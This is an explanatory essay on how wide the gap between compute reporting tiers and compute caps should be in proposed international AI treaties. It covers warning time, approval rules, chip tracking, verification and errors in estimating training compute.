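# How wide the gap between an AI compute reporting tier and a compute cap should be

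## Reporting tiers, compute caps and the gap between them

An AI model gets its abilities from training, a long computation that adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until they fit a large body of data. Since 2023, several researchers and campaign groups have drafted international agreements that would limit the size of this computation. Many of the drafts set two thresholds. Developers must declare any planned training run above the lower threshold, the *reporting tier*, to an authority, which may monitor the run or require a licence for it. Nobody may carry out a run above the upper threshold, the *compute cap*.

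Drafters have to decide how far below the compute cap to set the reporting tier. With a wide gap, the authority hears early about a project that is growing towards the cap, and a developer who miscounts by a modest factor still has to report. But a wide gap also produces many reports about runs that could not have hurt anyone. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so both thresholds give less protection every year unless they are lowered.

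### Why the limits fall on compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, it takes about 53 chips to reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and about 5,300 to reach 10^24.

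Drafters worry about what a model can do, and the amount of arithmetic used to train it is an odd substitute for that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task), says it would ideally limit capabilities directly, but that developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain the model. Developers can estimate compute before the training run starts.

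Heim and Koessler add practical advantages. Compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so small developers mostly escape the rules. And it correlates with ability through scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall as its training compute rises.

Compute correlates imperfectly with capability. MIRI points out that scaling laws predict an abstract error score, which someone must then connect to real-world abilities, and that they assume fixed algorithms and data quality, though both are improving fast. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would therefore use a compute threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and base most further measures on evaluations of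 those models. They think regulators may base precautionary measures on compute alone if they can lift them later.

That position strongly supports a reporting tier but supports a cap much less, because a cap stops a run before anyone has evaluated anything. MIRI would reply that with this technology the evaluation may come too late. The disagreement is about whether tests would reveal dangerous abilities while there was still time to act. A reporting tier is enough for someone who expects gradual, visible warning signs, but anyone who doesn't will also want a low cap.

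### The gap as a ratio

The *gap* is the cap divided by the tier, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a tier of 10^22 FLOP give a hundredfold gap. Training runs between the tier and the cap form the *band*. These runs are legal but must be declared to the authority. If the tier equalled the cap, the band would be empty, and every run that had to be declared would also be forbidden.

The gap between a reporting tier and a cap is better measured as a ratio than as a difference. With a cap of 10^24 and a tier of 10^22, the difference is 9.9 × 10^23, which is nearly the cap itself. Lowering the tier to 10^21 increases the difference by less than one per cent, although the authority then has to deal with runs ten times smaller. The ratio rises from 100 to 1,000.

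Expressing the gap as a ratio also suits the way training changes. Heim and Koessler report that AI training compute has grown about fourfold every year since 2010, and efficiency gains likewise multiply what a given amount of compute can achieve. Training time is also proportional to compute, so if a fixed set of chips needs one week to reach the tier, it needs a hundred weeks to reach a cap a hundred times higher.

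### What the drafts propose

The earliest pair of thresholds considered here is in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which sets a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21 FLOP and a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a longer draft by MIRI's governance team for a coalition led by the United States and China, sets its thresholds at 10^22 and 10^24. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, contain a worked example with much higher thresholds of 10^25 and 10^27.

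*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists thresholds of 10^25 and 10^27 for *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two co-authors, and a single cap of 10^25 for a 2025 proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a separate treaty by Bilge, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, with thresholds of 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25.

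| Proposal | Tier (FLOP) | Cap (FLOP) | Gap | What the tier triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 | 10^24 | 1,000x | Developer must show safeguards |
| Scher and colleagues, new models | 10^22 | 10^24 | 100x | Prior report and written approval |
| Scher and colleagues, post-training | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10x | Prior report and written approval |
| *A Narrow Path*, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^25 | 10^27 | 100x | Licence |
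| Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human | 10^25 | 10^27 | 100x | Registration in a database |
| Bilge, as described by Scholefield and colleagues | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 250x | Only a joint international laboratory may train |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | none listed | 10^25 | none | none listed |

The third row covers *post-training*, which is further training of a finished model, such as fine-tuning it on new examples. Scher and colleagues treat any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and cap it at 10^23 FLOP. By their count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have probably released the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues reason that governments cannot stop people from using those models but can stop large modifications to them.

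A hundredfold gap is the most common, but proposals place it at very different compute levels. The cap in MIRI's draft is a tenth of Aguirre's reporting tier. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which MIRI puts at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal under MIRI's draft and would not require registration under Aguirre's proposal. The ratio therefore describes how the authority divides its attention once somebody has decided where the danger begins, not how strict a proposal is.

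The numbers are not quite comparable either. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit operations, or use the raw total if that is higher. Aguirre counts all the compute that fed into a model, including data preparation and the training of any larger model whose outputs it learned from. Heim and Koessler would leave out post-training, because in 2024 it usually added only about 1% to the total. They accept, though, that it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The 1% estimate predates reasoning models, whose developers use a lot of reinforcement learning after the main training run.

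Several proposals require more than a report at the reporting tier. Under MIRI's draft, the developer must file a report before the run, and then inspectors from the United States and from China, physically present at the facility, must each approve it in writing. Either can refuse, so the requirement is effectively a licence. *A Narrow Path* asks for an explicit licence, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and the campaign group ControlAI also proposes a training licence at 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre's requirements are the lightest of the group. Koopmanschap and Barten class his lower threshold as licensing too, but in his own example American companies only have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP with a regulator, and whether he requires advance approval depends on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is.

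A thousandfold gap between the reporting tier and the cap is more reasonable if developers in it only have to register their runs than if they need a licence, because they can proceed once they register but must wait for a licence. MIRI's draft reduces the waiting by letting its technical body presume approval for classes of work it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

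The caps also have exceptions. MIRI's technical body could authorise runs above 10^24, but either the United States or China could veto them. Aguirre's prohibition lasts until an international agreement lifts it, and Miotti's treaty would let a new agency lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Scholefield and colleagues note that Miotti and Wasil, in a separate paper, reserve runs above 10^24 for a multinational consortium.

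### The reasons for the numbers

MIRI has given the longest explanation of its numbers. It argues for a cap of 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how much compute would produce superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. With so much at stake, MIRI prefers a limit well below the compute used to train the largest existing models, which it does not yet consider dangerous in the relevant sense. The cap is slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 used, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

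MIRI also set the figure low to allow for delay. It imagined an agreement taking effect one or two years later, and cited research that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, with newer data suggesting a faster decline. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on the day of signing would therefore be better, perhaps much better, than a 2025 model trained with the same compute. MIRI calls the choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

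Its case for a tier of 10^22 is mostly practical. Models trained at that scale have so far looked harmless, and the threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Monitoring the band would also show the authority what algorithmic progress was happening despite the agreement's ban on certain AI research, so that it could adjust the thresholds.

Hardware limits give a further, more exact reason for the gap. MIRI's draft would require any cluster larger than 16 *H100-equivalents* to sit in a declared and monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP/s.) Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of them, using 8-bit numbers and running at half their rated speed, would reach the tier of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the cap of 10^24 in two years. A person with a small undeclared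 cluster could therefore reach the tier quite easily, but reaching the cap would take a run of unprecedented length, which someone might well notice.

This calculation comes closer than anything else in the drafts to justifying the gap, because it ties both thresholds to one physical object. MIRI defends each number separately and doesn't argue for a hundredfold ratio, but an argument can be pieced together from what it says. Besides its gamble about 10^24 FLOP, MIRI accepts the risk that secret research after the agreement begins will make superintelligence possible with 10^22 FLOP, the most that anyone may use unmonitored. Suppose that 10^24 FLOP is only just safe with the old methods. Then unmonitored runs remain safe as long as secret research improves efficiency by less than a factor of a hundred. On that reading, the size of the gap matters because it determines how much secret progress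 can occur before unmonitored runs become dangerous.

Miotti gives no reason for either number in the articles that set them. Aguirre compares his registration threshold with the 10^26 FLOP in a 2023 American executive order, but does not discuss its distance from the cap. He does give a minimum ratio for a liability rule. Developers of advanced general AI would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that they would pay damages whether or not they had been careless, but models below a compute threshold "at least 10x lower than the caps" would be exempt. He does not explain how he arrived at the factor of ten.

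The ratios are also most likely a by-product of drafters setting each threshold at a round power of ten. Four of the six in the table are exactly 100 or 1,000, and *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* repeat the hundredfold step in their separate limits on hardware speed (10^17 and 10^19 FLOP/s in the first, 10^18 and 10^20 in the second).

### Thresholds in current law, and the largest runs

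Legislators have so far used compute thresholds as Heim and Koessler recommend, to trigger duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. According to a reader's comment on MIRI's post, California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. Neither law caps training compute, so neither has a gap between a reporting tier and a cap. The American executive order of 2023 also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration rescinded it. California's governor vetoed an earlier state bill, SB 1047, that used the same figure.

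These thresholds are far above most of the treaty tiers. MIRI's 10^22 is a thousand times lower than the European threshold and ten thousand times lower than the Californian one. The same commenter thought that legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than from an analysis of safety, and warned that MIRI's numbers would fall outside the range regulators are used to considering. MIRI's author largely agreed about how legislators had chosen, and hoped the post would help supply the missing safety analysis. Part of the difference, though, comes from what the thresholds are for. A law meant only to gather information about the most capable models can set its threshold near the frontier, but a tier that guards a cap has to sit below the cap, and a cap meant to halt progress has to sit near or below the frontier.

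Frontier models now far exceed the lower caps. MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. All of these exceed the caps in MIRI's and Miotti's drafts and the one that Koopmanschap and Barten list for Al Ramiah and colleagues. They fall at or above the tier in Aguirre's scheme and in *A Narrow Path*, so those two are the only proposals in the table designed to leave most of today's large models in the band.

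How much longer they can do so is uncertain, because companies seldom publish their training compute and outsiders have confident estimates for only some models. As a rough projection, fourfold annual growth would multiply GPT-4's training compute by about 128 in the three and a half years after its release in March 2023. If the trend held, the largest runs of late 2026 would use more than 10^27 FLOP, above the highest cap any of these drafters has proposed.

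## How much warning a gap gives

A warning is useful only while someone can still stop the run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why a finished model is much harder to deal with than a training run. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. The parameters of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy. A government that deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove to its rivals that no copy survived, and inspectors would have to check what even small clusters were running. Barnett, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, concludes that preventing the training would be far easier.

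A reporting tier below the cap gives the authority some time to step in, and how much depends on what it is watching for. It may want to catch a run on its way past the cap, know years ahead which developers are getting close, or find out whether anyone has discovered a better way to train. Widening the gap beyond about tenfold does little to help stop a run in progress, but it can add years of notice about a developer whose runs keep growing.

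### A run in progress

Suppose that the authority learns of a run at the moment the run crosses the tier. Write R for the tier and C for the cap, both in FLOP, and let the developer's cluster work at a steady P FLOP per second. The cluster still has C − R operations to perform before it reaches the cap, which takes (C − R)/P seconds. The gap, g, is C/R, so R equals C/g, and the formula becomes:

time left = (C/P) × (1 − 1/g)

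C/P is the time the cluster would take to reach the cap from zero. The expression in the second pair of brackets is the share of that time remaining when the run crosses the tier. That share is 50% with a twofold gap, 90% with a tenfold gap, 99% with a hundredfold gap, and 99.9% with a thousandfold gap. A tenfold gap therefore gives most of the warning time that any gap could give.

The cluster's speed matters far more. The table extends Scher and colleagues' figures for 16 H100s to larger clusters at the same speed per chip.

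| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

These are simple extrapolations, and a real cluster would take somewhat longer because its chips have to wait for each other, but they show that the width of the gap matters little here. On 10,000 H100s, a tenfold gap between the tier and the cap would give the authority about 25 hours, a hundredfold gap just under 28 hours, and a thousandfold gap only 15 minutes more than that.

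Whether 28 hours is enough depends on how fast anyone can respond. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights. If they set off at once, a run on 10,000 H100s would be a little under half finished when they arrived. A run on 100,000 H100s would have reached the cap about nine hours earlier.

The two years of warning at the other end of the table would help only if someone reported or detected the run. The owner of 16 chips would be legally required to report a run above 10^22 FLOP, but an owner who planned to continue to 10^24 would presumably ignore that requirement. MIRI concedes that probably nobody can reliably monitor clusters of this size.

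Whatever the gap, halving a cluster's speed, P, doubles the warning. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body may limit how fast chips calculate or exchange data, mainly so that a cluster licensed to run existing models can't train new ones. A higher cap also lengthens the warning, but it allows more powerful models. On 100,000 H100s, a run would need about 28 hours to reach Aguirre's tier of 10^25 FLOP and about 117 days to reach his cap of 10^27. His gap is a hundredfold, like MIRI's, but it gives a thousand times as much warning on the same cluster.

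Assuming a steady P can overstate how much warning the authority gets. A developer could start on a small cluster, cross the tier there, and then move the partly trained model to a much larger one. The time left would then depend on the largest cluster the developer could get.

The formula misses one benefit of a wider gap. With a twofold gap, a developer already has a model trained with half the permitted compute when the authority first hears of it. With a tenfold gap the figure is 10%, and with a hundredfold gap it is 1%. The capability of this unfinished model matters because nobody can verify that a model has been permanently deleted. This favours a gap wider than tenfold, but how much wider depends on whether a model trained with a tenth of the permitted compute would itself be worrying.

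MIRI's tenfold gap for post-training gives the least warning. A run on 10,000 H100s would cross it in about two and a half hours. The developer also starts with a finished model, so interrupting the run would still leave a model at least as capable as the original.

### Approval before the start

If a large cluster can cross the band in hours, the authority has to know about the run before it begins. Both published versions of MIRI's rule require a report before the start, but they differ in what happens next.

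One version is on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It lets the developer proceed if the international agency has not replied within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline by sending a notice, as often as it likes, and governments can appeal if they think the delay is excessive. The version by Scher and colleagues requires written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors and sets no deadline, so the developer cannot proceed if either fails to reply.

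A run to 10^24 FLOP takes a little over a day on 10,000 H100s, while the waiting period is 30 days. The tier determines which runs have to wait. For clusters of that size, nearly all of the warning comes from the waiting period, and the gap between the tier and the cap adds about a day.

If silence counts as approval, an overworked authority could let a dangerous run begin because nobody opened the file, and perhaps nobody would ever find out. The authority can easily guard against this by extending the deadline, but it has to remember to. If runs need signatures, an overworked authority holds up harmless ones, and either government could refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to safety. Developers would complain about these delays, so at least someone would notice the problem. The signature rule is safer for an agreement that treats a single missed run as a possible catastrophe.

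A treaty could also use both rules, letting smaller runs start if the agency hasn't responded within 30 days and requiring signed approval for larger ones. Runs of 2 × 10^22 and 9 × 10^23 FLOP both fall in MIRI's band, but the second uses 45 times as much compute and is just below the prohibition. Treating the two ends of the band differently makes more sense the wider the band is.

Once a run has approval, the two versions are similar. The developer must hand over the training code and an estimate of the total compute, and give officials supervised access to the data. Officials may approve a set of small changes in advance, ask for copies of the model during training, and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. They can also compare the cluster's actual compute use with the developer's estimate.

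Nobody checks a run below the tier, so the width of the gap determines how far such a run would have to exceed its planned compute to break the cap. If the tier were half the cap, a developer could plan a run at 40% of the cap, report nothing, and break the cap by running it for two and a half times as long as planned. With a hundredfold gap, an unreported run would have to use at least a hundred times its planned compute, which nobody could plausibly call an accident, even allowing for errors in estimating compute.

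### Notice over several years

A developer usually reaches a given scale by way of smaller runs. If its largest run grows by a factor r every year, the time it takes to get from the tier to the cap is:

years of notice = log g / log r

The value of r could be the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler report, or as much as fivefold, the top of a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Scher and colleagues cite. The table shows the resulting years of notice and the share of a single run that remains when it reaches the tier.

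| Gap | Share of the run still to come | Years of notice at 4x growth | Years of notice at 5x growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10x | 90% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100x | 99% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 1,000x | 99.9% | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The share of the run still to come hardly changes after the second row, but each further factor of ten in the gap adds another 1.4 to 1.7 years of warning.

Suppose a developer does a training run of 10^22 FLOP one year and a run five times larger each year after that. Its first three runs use 10^22, 5 × 10^22 and 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the fourth would use 1.25 × 10^24, which is over MIRI's cap. With the reporting tier at 10^22, the authority would see three runs before the one it would have to forbid, but with the tier at 10^23 it would see only one, and would have a year to find out who the developer is, what chips it owns and whether it intends to stop.

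The trend behind these figures describes the leading companies' largest runs, which are limited by money and chips, so it is a poor guide to small runs. If a run at MIRI's cap costs around a million dollars, one at its tier costs about ten thousand at the same price per operation. A well-funded newcomer does not need 2.9 years to increase its spending from ten thousand dollars to a million. Its first report to the authority might concern a run just under the cap.

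At Aguirre's thresholds, the same arithmetic gives ten million dollars at the tier and a billion at the cap. Few developers could raise that much quickly, so the growth trend is probably a reasonable guide there. But the leading companies may already have passed his cap, since the rough projection given earlier puts the largest runs of late 2026 above 10^27 FLOP. The estimate of years of notice is therefore most reliable when the cap is expensive to reach and the leading developers have not yet reached it. None of the drafts now clearly meets both conditions, though a draft with a higher cap could.

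Registering chips can give earlier notice than reporting training runs. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would have 120 days to draw up a register of all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, listing their location, the type and number of chips, and how the chips are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any planned transfer of chips 14 days ahead. An authority with this register would learn that a company was assembling 10,000 chips before the company had trained anything on them. Reports of training runs would add most when developers rent chips, because the register would list only the cloud company.

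### What the band shows about new methods

Inspectors could also learn from a run's training code and from the model it produces. MIRI's draft agreement would ban research into much better general training methods and let runs in the band use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues explain that an unlisted technique in the training code would be evidence that forbidden research had taken place. The draft also provides for tests of models trained in the band.

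These tests would be useful even if every developer obeyed the rules. Suppose the technical body tests several models each year that took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If one year's models are clearly better than the previous year's, the methods or the data have improved, because the compute has not changed. The body could then lower the thresholds to match.

A lower reporting tier gives more warning because developers try new methods on small models first. According to MIRI, companies have traditionally used small training experiments to predict how capable a big model might be. Lowering the tier from 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP would catch an experiment at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, perhaps a year or more before anyone used the method at full scale.

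Inspectors may not find much. An honest developer would use only approved techniques, so its models would contain few surprises, while a dishonest one could keep its experiments below the tier, where nobody would look at the code. Inspectors would most likely find a forbidden method that somebody had tested in secret and then tried to use in a bigger run. That would still be useful, since scaling the method up would be the dangerous step, but they would learn of the secret research late. Scher and colleagues also worry that some advances come with little warning, and no gap, however wide, would help much with those.

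An authority would learn more from the band under a treaty that did not restrict research, because companies would use their latest methods in every large run. It could follow progress almost as it happened if registration gave it access to the models or their code, which Aguirre's light registration duty might not do. The drafts that require the most information at the tier also restrict research, so honest developers would have the least new to report under them.

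### Whether anyone can check the reports

All of this assumes that developers report their runs truthfully. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no existing regime can independently check, by technical means, that a reported figure is correct or that a developer has declared every required run. The American executive order of 2023 relied on cloud companies to identify and report their customers' large training runs. That can work for rented chips, but not for a developer who owns the cluster and wants to hide it.

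Governments can look for hidden clusters from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites, with some help from other sources, can still locate most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts of power. Below that size, detection becomes much harder because the facilities look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Scher and colleagues similarly think that finding clusters of 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, that finding clusters of 1,000 is uncertain, and that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

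The 10,000 figure could be too high or too low. Koopmanschap and Barten take it from a single open study and note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The figure also applies only if nobody is trying to conceal the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

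Taken at face value, the figure means that a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, 10^25 in 12 days and 10^27 in a little over three years. Satellites could therefore give reasonable support to a cap of 10^27, since a developer would need a bigger and more visible site to reach it much sooner, but they could do little for a cap of 10^24 or 10^25. Every reporting tier in the drafts is at or below 10^25, so outside detection alone could not enforce any of them.

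Enforcing a low tier depends on knowing where the chips are. This is a more promising approach because only a few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one firm, TSMC in Taiwan, produces almost all of the most advanced processors, that three firms make the memory these need, and that only ASML in the Netherlands builds a crucial type of chipmaking machine. Inspectors at those companies could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. This works about as well for a hundred chips as for a hundred thousand, so it would still work with a low tier. If governments tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

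That one search is the weak point. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, one per cent of them would make a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s.

This is why Barnett cares more about the number of missing chips than their share of the total. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so most of it is easy to register, but a small remainder could still be enough for a prohibited run. He adds that smuggled chips may have left no sales records, that armed forces may refuse to open their data centres to foreigners, and that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it signs.

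Lowering the tier and building the chip register therefore have to go together. A treaty that set its tier at 10^22 FLOP without tracking chips would collect reports mostly from people who posed no threat. With a good register, the authority could place monitors in the facilities to measure power use or rerun part of a declared computation and check it against the declaration. The monitors would then use the tier to decide which runs to examine.

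### Warning without a cap, and its price

Some governments might want the warning from a reporting tier but not a cap. In August 2026, Mark Daley examined such an arrangement in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy. He imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which each must declare in advance any training run above a certain size and allow the other to monitor it, but may make its models as large as it likes.

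Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap but thinks it useful, because it makes surprises less harmful to both sides while letting them carry on. In his view, if both governments believe that a short lead in AI soon disappears, each gains from knowing what the other is doing. But if a lead might bring lasting dominance, the country in front has good reason to refuse the bargain, since warning its rival would weaken its advantage.

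The two governments have so far agreed to something much looser. After the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American side announced a regular dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement. It compares them to the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce misunderstandings during the Cold War. An incident channel is also used after something has gone wrong, whereas a reporting tier is meant to give notice beforehand.

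The harder problem in Daley's article is that checks can expose secrets. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a facility has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do military work. A rival could store the records and extract more from them years later with better AI. Each additional check therefore adds both assurance and exposure, and Daley argues that improving one can make the other worse.

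In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Each government chose its number by judging how much doubt it could accept and how much spying it would tolerate, not by a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

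The same trade-off applies to the width of the gap. A lower tier brings more laboratories and smaller facilities under inspection, and MIRI's draft requires developers to show officials the complete training code and data for each run in the band. In the version of the draft on If Anyone Builds It, the agency keeps the details of declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the agency shares information about these runs with the United States and China so that each can check independently. This gives both governments more confidence in the result, but any developer in the band must expect information about its work to reach two foreign governments, or one foreign government and its own.

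Daley wants monitoring systems to separate the proof of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected side verify what the monitors collected and kept. He considers this unproven against a determined state. If it can't work, governments will probably resist a low reporting tier most strongly for the facilities where they have the most to hide, which are also the ones their rivals most want to see.

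## How much room measurement error needs

Even an honest developer can report the wrong figure, because developers usually have to estimate training compute before a run starts, from quantities they know only roughly. If a run will reach the cap but the developer estimates half that, the tier has to be at or below half the cap to catch it. The likely size of the error therefore sets a minimum gap. On most reasonable assumptions that minimum is between twofold and sixfold, far less than the hundredfold gap in most of the drafts.

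### Two ways to count operations

Anyone estimating training compute can start from the chips or from the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should apply the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, give a formula for each. The first is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips achieve. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator whose developer used 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

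Utilisation is the hardest of the four to know. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's research centre, puts it between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. If 1,000 H100s train a model for 20 days at 60% utilisation, they perform about 1.04 × 10^24 operations, just over MIRI's cap. At 20%, they perform 3.5 × 10^23, about a third of the cap. Someone who knew exactly which chips ran and for how long, but not their utilisation, couldn't tell whether the developer had broken the rule.

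The peak speed can also distort the estimate. A chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the estimate depends on which format the developer used, and many developers mix formats within one run. When nobody can separate the work done in each format, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the smallest one, so that any error is an overestimate.

The second formula ignores the chips:

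C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of *tokens* (words or fragments of words) in the training data, counted again each time the model goes through them. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^24 FLOP.

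This formula leaves out some of the arithmetic, including work that grows with the length of each text, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. Using the wrong inputs causes larger errors. For example, some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and an estimate that included all of them would be several times too high.

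The short formula can also greatly undercount the compute used in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how well they went. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a developer generated ten tokens for every one it trained on, generation would take 20 operations per parameter and training only 6, so the formula would capture less than a quarter of the total. The chip-based formula would include everything if the developer used its own chips, but it can't separate one kind of work from another.

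The two formulas can give very different results. The European Commission estimates that one of its examples, a language model with a billion parameters, used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 chip-hours and an assumed 50% utilisation. By the second formula, that much compute would mean training on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest token count for any other model in the Commission's list. Utilisation may have been much lower than the Commission assumed, or the chip-hours may have included other work, such as running a larger model to help train the small one.

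### How large the error is

A developer knows its own chips, logs and data, so its error should be small once a run is over. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database, each pair made with two different methods, and found that the methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs were guesses. Given the standard deviation, a few of the 23 pairs probably differed by more than a factor of two. Agreement between the methods is only partial evidence of accuracy, because both usually rely on what the developer has disclosed.

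Before a run, the developer has to predict how heavily the chips will be utilised and how long the run will last. It can usually do this fairly well because it has to reserve the chips in advance. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues estimate that this reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

An outsider's error depends on what records it can get. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud companies already record their customers' chip types and chip-hours for billing. An authority with those records would know everything in the first formula except utilisation and number format. If it assumed 35% utilisation and the true figure was between 20% and 60%, its estimate would be off by at most a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. Not knowing whether the developer used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers could raise the worst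 case to about 2.4. It is therefore fair to assume an error of a factor of two for an outsider with good records, and a factor of three for one with patchy records.

Without records, the error could be much larger. An authority could estimate the size of a cluster from its power use, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has published figures for how often this method mistakes other heavy computing for AI training. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and a hostile owner could interfere with them. Chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop tamper-resistant meters, and it would take about four more years before enough chips had them.

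### The European margin

The European Commission lets companies estimate compute by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. They should make the estimate before the main training run begins, because by then they have already planned the run and allocated the chips. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. If it is below, they must track actual and expected compute throughout training and the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold. The notice must give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, which is more precision than a 30% margin justifies.

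Erben and colleagues would ask for the first notice a little earlier, when the company finalises its allocation of chips. They think this typically happens three or four weeks before training starts. The company would then file more detailed reports after training and again when it had finished the model.

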